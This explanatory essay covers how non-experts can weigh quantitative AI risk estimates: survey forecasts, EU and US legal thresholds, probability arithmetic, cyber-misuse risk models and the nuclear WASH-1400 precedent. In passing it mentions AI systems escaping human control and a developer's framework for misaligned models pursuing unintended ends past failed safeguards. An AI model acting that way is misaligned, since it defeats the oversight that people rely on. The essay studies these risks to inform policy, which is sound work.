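# How non-experts should judge quantitative AI risk estimates they cannot audit

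## What risk numbers about AI reach officials, and why can they not audit them?

An AI risk estimate gives the likelihood and scale of a possible harm from artificial intelligence, as a number, a range or a rating such as "low". Companies that build AI, forecasting organisations and research institutes produce these estimates, mostly about catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on a power grid or a system that escapes human control. Ministers, legislators, civil servants and voters receive them, but most cannot inspect the data, calculations or expert judgments behind them. They also get conflicting advice about how seriously to take the estimates. Some specialists want serious AI risks quantified because they think policymakers still guess without numbers, but less openly. Others dismiss much of the exercise as numerology, by which they mean that the evidence does not determine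 the numbers and very different ones could be defended equally well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains a fairly careful set of such numbers. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate), mostly about outcomes that would be known within a few years. It also asked how likely AI was to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert answered 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

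For nearer dates, the same experts gave 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 in the slow scenario, and 1% and 5% in the rapid one. The institute describes the rapid estimates as roughly five times the slow ones, which fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 they are more than twelve times as high.

The forecasters wrote down their reasons for the 10% figure. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. These are sensible things to argue about, but they are reasons for a higher or lower number, and it is hard to see how they would yield 10% rather than 4% or 25%.

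### Four kinds of number

Panel forecasts like these are judgments, and so are individual researchers' estimates. In September 2026, issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. This estimate should not be read as agreement with the panel's 10%, because extinction is far worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, a decade is much shorter than the time to 2100, and the panel's figure holds only if progress is rapid.

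Other numbers come from risk models, which break the path to a disaster into steps, assign each step a probability and combine the probabilities. The official sees the result, perhaps as expected deaths or damage per year. This figure looks less like an opinion than Hubinger's does, though many of its inputs may have come from opinions.

Company reports often contain words instead of figures, which EU rules expressly allow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, through which developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", as a matrix such as "probability: unlikely"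 by "impact: high", or as a matrix of percentages and euros. Companies can therefore comply by sending Brussels anything from a single adjective to a probability distribution. An adjective is much harder to use, because one author may write "unlikely" for one chance in five and another for one in a thousand, and a reader cannot tell which is meant unless the company has defined the word in advance.

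The remaining kind of number is the threshold, a level at which somebody is supposed to act. Strictly, a threshold is not an estimate, but an official needs an estimate, or a substitute for one, to know whether a model has crossed it.

### What the thresholds measure

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a developer or regulator should act, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths. A capability threshold uses a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, and triggers safeguards when the model can, for example, guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

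*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. It argues that risk thresholds are more principled, since harm is what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. A company can test whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but not how many attackers there will be or how competent they will be.

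Under the European Commission's Code, developers must define tiers for each systemic risk by what models can do, and they may add risk estimates to the definitions. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must also estimate the probability of the risk and justify why their tiers keep it acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for factors such as the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk, and each developer writes its own acceptance criteria. An official who hears that a model is "below the threshold" has therefore usually learned something about its test results but little about the chance that anyone will be hurt.

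The Code lets developers work together on one forecast. Each company's published policy on catastrophic risk (usually called a frontier safety framework) must estimate when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". Pooling could reduce the effect of one company's optimism or its commercial interest in a particular date. It would do less to correct errors the companies share, and the pool would be small, since the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. The forecast also covers when a capability will arrive, not how likely a catastrophe is. Its advantage is that anyone can check it against what happened within a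 few years.

American laws and bills define the size of the harm more exactly. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, lacks this condition. If a model helped 60 poisoners kill one person each in separate incidents, the total would exceed SB 53's threshold for deaths but fall outside its definition.

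None of this fixes a probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 53, but it also defines acceptable mitigation. Mitigation must be enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and magnitude of both. The bill also directs developers to identify "risk thresholds", but these are capability thresholds in the terms used here, because they are described as a way to assess whether a model has a *capability* that could pose a catastrophic risk.

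Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this lets companies with a strong incentive to release their models weigh the risks against the benefits. The objection is reasonable, but the July bill included outside checks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the benefit-against-risk definition as the benchmark for independent verification organisations, which the government would license and the largest developers would have to hire. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. But the verification organisations would still have to apply a test that depends on a probability, and the definition gives no method for estimating it.

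The bill has since changed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version as introduced on 23 July and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote on 4 December that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have overridden state rules of this kind. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original bill, is not formally on the new one. Anyone relying on the July definition of acceptable mitigation should first check whether the current text keeps it.

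Set side by side, these texts and forecasts turn out to describe quite different events:

| Source | Harm in question | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
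| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | A decade | Above 10% |
| SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None | None |

The panel's death threshold for a "major harm event" is close to the one in the legal definition of a catastrophe, but its threshold for financial damage is a hundred times higher. A legislator therefore could not simply apply the 62% to SB 53. The word "catastrophe" alone doesn't tell a reader how much harm is meant, since it covers fifty deaths in the California law and more than eight hundred million in the survey.

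### The little probability theory that the rest requires

Some probabilities are frequencies. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, and with enough records of that sort an analyst can count how often losses of a given size occur. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, because none has happened. The panel's 10% is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly a person expects something. Degrees of belief can still be useful. We trust a weather forecaster's 10%, which is also a degree of belief, because a great many days of forecasts have shown that the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% forecast.

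A probability also needs a period. If the chance of a disaster is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

At 1% a year, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, over ten years, and about 52% between now and 2100. The formula can also convert a cumulative risk into an annual rate. The panel's rapid-progress figures correspond to roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Hubinger's "above 10% within a decade" corresponds to a little over 1% a year, which is at least five times the panel's rate for the same years, and for a worse outcome, so the two 10% figures do not agree.

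The panel's two headline figures are conditional probabilities. Each is the chance of a catastrophe given a certain pace of progress. The overall chance also depends on how likely each pace is. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would calculate an overall risk of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, which is 4%. Someone who gave it a 50% chance would get 6%. Quoting "10% by 2100" in a speech without the condition treats rapid progress as certain.

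Conditional figures can also be multiplied together. The experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 31% chance by 2035. This is approximate because a group's median answers don't necessarily multiply the way one person's answers do.

Expected harm is probability times size. The major harm event at its smallest, 50 deaths, gives 0.62 × 50, or 31 expected deaths. The catastrophe gives at least 16 million even in the slow scenario, which is 2% of some 800 million people. This is why people who take such forecasts seriously worry most about the least likely event in the table, and why errors in small probabilities matter so much. The test in the July FRONTIER Act can be illustrated with invented amounts. A company expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits, and the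 accident it fears would cost $5 trillion. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model passes. At 10%, it is $500 billion and the model fails. The slow and rapid scenarios have these same two probabilities, and two honest experts could easily differ by as much.

Last, a single best guess leaves out the range around it. For cybercrime under rapid progress, the median expert forecast $70 billion of reported losses in 2031, with one chance in four of $93 billion or more. An official who heard only the $70 billion figure could not tell how likely the higher losses were. The catastrophe figures in the institute's summary are medians without any such range. A panel whose members all answered 10% has the same median as one where half the answers fell between near zero and 10% and the other half between 10% and 60%. I doubt any minister would want to treat those two panels alike.

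### Three obstacles to an audit

Auditing a risk number means checking whether the evidence supports it. The first obstacle is secrecy, which affects some readers much more than others. Developers who sign the European Commission's Code give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them, but citizens have no right to see these versions. Under the July FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, companies could redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, while licensed assessors would see everything. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would itself help people build one. Access rules can still let a few trusted readers see the material.

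Those readers then need the skill to judge it. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were far too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they complained that it was nobody's job there to follow what was happening at the frontier of AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with a proposed American framework, whose checks on new models would be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, allows. Officials who rely on outside assessors still need the skill to judge the assessors' work. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an official would have to find every element of an assessor's plan adequate before granting a licence, which takes much of the expertise the assessor was meant to supply. Still, money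 and better recruitment can do a lot to build that expertise within government.

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its questions and an analysis of the forecasters' reasons, and a government could hire a good statistician to read them, but the statistician would still have no catastrophes to compare with the 10%. Waiting would help little. If two forecasters give 2% and 10% for the same scenario and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, they will have given that outcome chances of 98% and 90%, so the evidence will favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.09. It would take about thirty-five independent centuries without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1. And if progress is rapid, nobody will learn whether the slow-progress forecast was any good.

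Experts face the same obstacle. They know far more than a legislator about how the models work, which may well improve their guesses, but they have not seen the outcomes either.

Some of the panel's other questions will have answers soon, but readers will still need to check the wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out, a distinction a newspaper reader might miss.

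Nobody can yet confirm that 10% is right, but an outsider can run legible checks, whose results a person can see without following the mathematics of the estimate. For example, the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot exceed the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. For 2100 under rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, so the figures pass this check. If they had been reversed, a citizen with no knowledge of statistics could have rejected them. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, since 1% and 1.5% would also have passed.

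## How is an AI risk estimate built, and which parts are judgment?

Suppose 100 criminals each attempt five cyberattacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 500 attempts, ten successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year. Most risk models of AI misuse are longer versions of this calculation. Engineers call the approach probabilistic risk assessment, and AI researchers borrowed it mainly from nuclear power.

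Now suppose AI helps the criminals. If it multiplies each of the four factors by 1.5, the loss rises about fivefold, to $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. A multiplier of 1.2 would only about double the loss, while a multiplier of 2 would raise it sixteenfold, to $160 million. Two analysts who chose 1.2 and 2 for a single factor would probably think each other reasonable, but if they made the same choices for all four, their totals would differ almost eightfold.

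Unrelated errors distort an estimate less than shared ones because they partly cancel out. If ten factors are multiplied together and each is off by about 10% in a random direction, the result will typically be off by about a third. If all ten are 10% too high, the result will be 2.6 times the right figure. Shared errors are quite likely in AI risk models because the same few people usually estimate every factor, and someone who overrates AI's help with one part of an attack will tend to overrate it for the others.

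### The six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI describe how to build a risk model in six steps. SaferAI is a research organisation that wants AI companies to measure risk as well as their models' abilities.

The modellers start by choosing scenarios. They classify cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations, far too many to model. They keep the ones that are plausible given past attacks and in which AI could make a difference. They acknowledge that this favours familiar kinds of attack. They defend the choice for a forecast of the next twelve months, when wholly new kinds will probably cause only a small share of the harm, but the same choice would be hard to defend for a ten-year forecast.

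Next they break each scenario into parts:

$$\text{annual harm} = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k) \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and *D* is the damage from one success. Each *p* is the chance of completing one step of the attack, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it. The 2% in the opening example could come from five steps with a 46% chance each. If experts put each step at 56% instead, the estimate would rise to 5.5%. For some steps, an attacker can try two methods. If one works 30% of the time and the other 20%, and the two are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

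The third step is to set a baseline by estimating every factor for criminals who get no useful help from AI. The modellers base these estimates on incident reports, statistics and case studies, then ask a specialist to review them. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a planted error is probably easier to catch than one the whole field shares.

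The fourth step is to link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, to work out what a higher test score implies for a real attack. Nobody has measured that directly, so the fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. The specialists estimate uplift, the increase in attackers' ability to cause harm that comes from using AI. A typical question is roughly this: if a given task is the hardest that an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to produce a certain type of malware?

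Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and answer again. The modellers also encourage them to infer what else a system that solves the benchmark task could do. This is sensible because real crimes differ from benchmark tasks, but it means that each answer includes a good deal of reasoning about abilities no test has covered.

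### Combining the answers

The sixth step turns the answers into a total. An expert who says "2%" rarely means exactly 2%, so Murray and colleagues convert each answer into a curve showing how plausible the expert finds each possible value. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can lean to either side. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and if the curve has a single hump, its peak is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2).

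The curve's peak and its average can differ. With α = 3 and β = 99, the peak is at 2% but the average is 2.9%. With α = 2 and β = 50, the curve is wider, and the peak is still at 2% but the average is 3.8%. In the opening example, using these averages would raise the expected loss from $10 million to about $15 million and $19 million, respectively. Two experts with the same best guess can therefore produce different totals, and here the less certain expert produces the higher one.

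The modellers use a related curve, the PERT distribution, for quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers. It has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, and its average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. With a minimum of 50 attackers, a most likely value of 100 and a maximum of 400, the average is about 142.

A computer then draws one value at random from every curve, multiplies the values as in the opening example and records the total. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a large collection of totals. If a tenth of them exceed $40 million, the modellers can report a 10% chance that expected annual damage is above $40 million.

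In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and takes all the inputs from that person. Suppose one expert thinks AI multiplies each of the four factors by 1.2 and another thinks it doubles them. The total would then be about 2 times the baseline in half the rounds and 16 times in the other half, for an average of about 9. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each factor, the average would fall to about 6.6, and the sixteenfold result would occur in only about one round in sixteen. Taking all the inputs from one expert is better for readers because it keeps the disagreement visible.

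Readers can easily misread the spread of totals, which shows the experts' uncertainty about the average year but gives little indication of how much worse a bad year could be. When a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage, Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the risk, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. (Later papers cite it under another author's name, Barrett.) The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving up money or passwords, to state agencies stealing secrets. The team expressed all harm in dollars, although an attack on a power plant or hospital could also kill people.

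The team used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must find, exploit or repair. The study's "state of the art" refers to October 2025, when the best systems solved a little over half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. The team also modelled a "saturated" level, where a system can solve essentially all the tasks.

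Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, in which criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, locking a firm's files and demanding payment. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, and every estimate needed a range and a written reason. To reduce the work, the team skipped factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85%.

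For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. They gave a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high, even though the two groups gave similar probabilities. The team suspects that its simulated estimates of total risk may be systematically too low, which is plausible, but the humans' estimates could equally have been too high.

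Neither group was entirely consistent. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had ignored it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though the team had told them that it could also solve all the easier ones. A reader can spot this inconsistency without mathematics, although the team suggests that its own ranking of the tasks may partly explain it.

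In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than at the baseline, and higher still with AI that saturated the benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, while in others it came mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from current AI. The simulated experts reasoned, correctly, that AI already helps people write personalised messages and collect information about victims. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The estimate therefore came from a language model's general knowledge about phishing, and test scores on hacking puzzles added very little.

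In the models of the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, current AI *reduced* expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might hinder an attacker. But part of the apparent reduction came from how a language model describes uncertainty. The team found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages, as the two beta curves above illustrate.

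Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with relative judgments, such as which risks deserve attention first. However, the problem with the ranges may have changed the direction of a result as well as its size, so a cautious official would want human estimates for more than one scenario before relying on the ranking.

### Measured, elicited or assumed

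A reader can sort the inputs of such a model by where they came from. An input is measured if someone observed it, elicited if it is an answer to a question, and assumed if the modellers simply chose it. The cyber models look like this:

| Input | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' benchmark scores | Test results | Measured |
| Attackers, attempts, success rates and damage without AI | Incident data, case studies and expert review | Partly measured, partly elicited |
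| Uplift for ransomware against smaller firms | Nine human experts | Elicited |
| Uplift in the other eight scenarios | One language model in five roles | Elicited, though not from people |
| Which scenarios to include, and which benchmark to use for each factor | Modellers' choice, with expert advice | Assumed |
| Attackers' access to AI | Full access, with no working safeguards | Assumed |
| Defenders' response to AI | None | Assumed |
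| Effect of higher success rates on the number of attackers | None | Assumed |

The benchmark scores are the only input that anyone measured directly, and they do not measure risk. The baseline has better support than the remaining inputs, but criminals publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet, so sources can give widely different values for the same statistic.

The assumptions can also make the estimate too high or too low. If safeguards kept criminals from using an AI model, or defenders used AI to repair their systems faster, the real damage would be lower than the estimate. But if attacks succeeded twice as often and the easy profits attracted twice as many attackers, the damage would quadruple, while the risk model would predict only a doubling.

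### Asking whether a threshold is crossed

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that starts from the decision. It proposes estimating the probability that AI has raised cyber risk above the level society will tolerate. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item in the diagram has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states.

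In an example with invented figures, a network has two causes. There is a 60% chance that AI writes convincing scam messages and a 50% chance that email filters adapt quickly. If the messages are convincing, experts put the chance of crossing the threshold at 70% with slow filters and 20% with quick ones. If the messages are unconvincing, the chances are 10% with slow filters and 2% with quick ones. Weighting the four cases by their likelihood gives an overall chance of about 29%. If a test then establishes that the messages are convincing, the 60% becomes 100% and the overall chance rises to 45%, without anyone having to question the experts again.

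Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their steps, so the two approaches differ mainly in scope and output. Murray and colleagues model one type of attack and produce a dollar figure. Jackson and colleagues want to model the wider system, including how quickly defenders adapt, and estimate the probabilities of states such as "High" or "Intolerable". They illustrate their approach with phishing and offer it as a way to build thresholds, but they don't propose a definitive threshold.

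An official who has to decide whether to restrict a model might well find a probability of crossing a line more useful than a dollar figure, but somebody still has to decide where the line is. The sample threshold in the paper includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and Jackson and colleagues admit that it keeps some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds. They also describe the boundary of intolerable risk as a question for society that statistics cannot settle. A more practical difficulty is the size of the tables, since an effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four figures from the experts, while one with ten needs 1,024.

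### Multiplying words

Companies can use the same structure without any numbers. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic considers the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues ends its developer did not intend. In outline, the company writes this harm as a sum of products:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (\text{likelihood}_i \times \text{harm}_i \times \text{chance that safeguards fail}_i) + H_{\text{other}}$$

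The three products cover misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. All three concern eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic describes. The last term covers any other pathway, as well as misalignment that somebody creates deliberately.

Anthropic gives most of these terms verbal ratings. For known misalignment, the likelihood is "high", because it has seen examples, while the other two terms are "low". For unknown misalignment that affects most behaviour, the likelihood is "very low", the chance that safeguards fail is only "somewhat low", and the amount of harm has no rating. Separate ratings let a reader see, as a single overall rating would not, that Anthropic's case depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely, and much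 less on being able to contain it.

However, readers cannot multiply these terms without knowing what probability each rating stands for. If "low" means one in ten, two low terms multiply to one in a hundred, but if it means one in a thousand, they multiply to one in a million. The unrated term could be almost anything. A cybersecurity blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". A minister can learn from this that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

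### Why not ask for the total directly?

Some AI researchers doubt that breaking an estimate into parts improves it. They would instead give cybersecurity experts a full description of a new AI model and ask how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. The experts can then consider that profitable attacks attract more criminals, that victims who lose a lot of money improve their defences, and that governments may step in if losses become severe. A fixed formula may omit these effects, any one of which could matter more than the precise chance of completing a step.

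Murray and colleagues concede that a detailed model will inevitably miss some ways to carry out an attack that an expert might have considered without listing them. Experts who answer narrow questions may also imagine different attacks, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that differences in what people imagine are a bigger problem when the question is broad. One expert might picture a wave of small frauds and another a single attack on a bank, and nobody would notice the difference from their totals. Breaking a question up also shows where the risk comes from, which a company or government needs to know before deciding what to defend. The modellers can cite some research on elicitation from the 1980s and 1990s in favour of this approach, but they had not compared it with asking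 a broad question about AI risk when they made this reply.

The critics have a good point that easy agreement on the parts of an estimate can hide the most important dispute. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula that combines the answers, and the modellers chose that formula.

It is therefore still unclear which approach gives more accurate totals. But decomposition gives people who cannot audit either one more to question. If an expert answers only "$50 million a year", an outsider can question little except the expert's reputation. If the expert breaks the estimate into steps, the outsider can also ask why a step has a 46% chance, who said so, and how the total would change if it were 56% (a sensitivity analysis). When data are poor, though, adding steps can make an estimate look more exact while adding more guesses.

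### The weak points that modellers list themselves

That warning about detail comes from a workshop of 22 experts, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The paper lists weaknesses in the method, even though several of its authors built the models above and have good reason to want the method to succeed.

They write that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably be good at helping the malware escape detection. Conditional probabilities can account for some of this dependence if the experts really do imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded. Modelling every connection takes a lot of work, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Each connection also needs its own estimate, often from the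 same experts and with no better evidence.

Another weakness is that no team can model every route to a disaster. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many totals are in effect lower bounds, which makes them a poor basis for declaring a system safe. However, assuming that safeguards never work and defenders never adapt can raise a total. The total for nine scenarios is a lower bound on all cyber risk only if the estimates for those nine are not too high, and nobody knows whether they are.

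Using simulated experts raises a problem of circularity, because language models are estimating the risk from language models. This is unusually clear in the cyber study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five simulated experts and its own Cybench score helped define the "state of the art" whose danger they were assessing. This doesn't show that the model favoured itself, and its low estimates of quantities resembled those of the more cautious human experts in earlier tests. But a blind spot in the model's training could affect both its abilities and its assessment of them, and using five personas would not correct it. In one earlier comparison, simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups, but that result reflects the disagreement between the humans as much as the quality of the simulation.

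Risk models also share the main weakness of the panel's catastrophe forecasts, the lack of outcomes to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. Researchers could, for instance, give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they do than novices without it, and compare the result with the risk model's prediction.

Murray and colleagues offer one prediction that outsiders could test. One of their models indicates that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If AI systems reach that score and attacks per gang stay flat, readers of those firms' reports will be able to see that the model was wrong. An increase would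 be weaker evidence that the model was right, because AI, defences and criminal habits are all changing at once.

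## What did nuclear and aerospace regulators learn about calculated probabilities?

In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to know how likely a catastrophe at a nuclear reactor was, but they had none to count. They now have much the same problem with AI. The standard type of commercial reactor had run for about 200 reactor-years in the United States (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) without melting its fuel. An official 1957 study had estimated how bad an accident could be, but nobody then thought it possible to say how likely one was.

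In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to try. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, liked Rasmussen's plan but was uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, in a remark that appears in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Sixty people worked on it for three years, and the result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its number, WASH-1400. (The new commission had taken over the regulation of reactors that January.)

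The commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history with the same title as the report, that some of the officials also wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. Readers of AI risk estimates should recognise this motive.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks at a given reactor once in 10,000 years on average. Emergency cooling then needs both electricity and working pumps, and the core melts if either fails. The tree's first branch is the power, which has a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the power works, the second branch is the pumps, which have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The chance of a meltdown after a pipe break is therefore 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01, or about 0.012. Multiplying by 1 in 10,000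 gives one meltdown from this cause in about 830,000 years.

The 2 in 1,000 comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works back to its causes. In an illustration by Rasmussen's team, the safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current to control them. If each supply fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance that at least one fails is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current has a backup, so it fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. The analyst multiplies the chances of those two failures. If we invent chances of 1 in 10 for the grid and 1 in 100 for the diesels, we get 1 in 1,000.

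That multiplication is right only if the two failures are unrelated. If one grid failure in twenty came with something that also disabled the diesels, the chance of losing both would be about 6 in 1,000, six times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the diesels. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team knew about the problem and spent a lot of effort on it.

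The method is attractive because analysts can keep working backwards until they reach parts with a record of failures. Although nobody had seen a commercial core melt, the team could start from familiar failures such as stuck valves. Even so, it had to take much of its data from coal and oil plants and chemical works, and plausible failure rates for a single part often spanned a factor of 10 or 100.

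### Reactors and meteorites

The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the hundred reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. The team thought most meltdowns would kill nobody. It estimated a one in a million chance each year that any of the hundred reactors would kill 1,000 or more people. In its executive summary, it pointed out that a meteorite was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre. It gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

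A reader with no engineering knowledge could have questioned the meteorite comparison, because it counted only people who would die soon after the accident. In the same summary, the team estimated that a severe accident, with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, would cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That is several thousand cancers in all, and a hundred reactors would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year. If most of those cancers were fatal, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about a hundred times as likely as the meteorite. The team disclosed the restriction in a footnote, which was much harder to remember than the comparison, and explained that it lacked comparable figures on delayed deaths from other kinds of accident.

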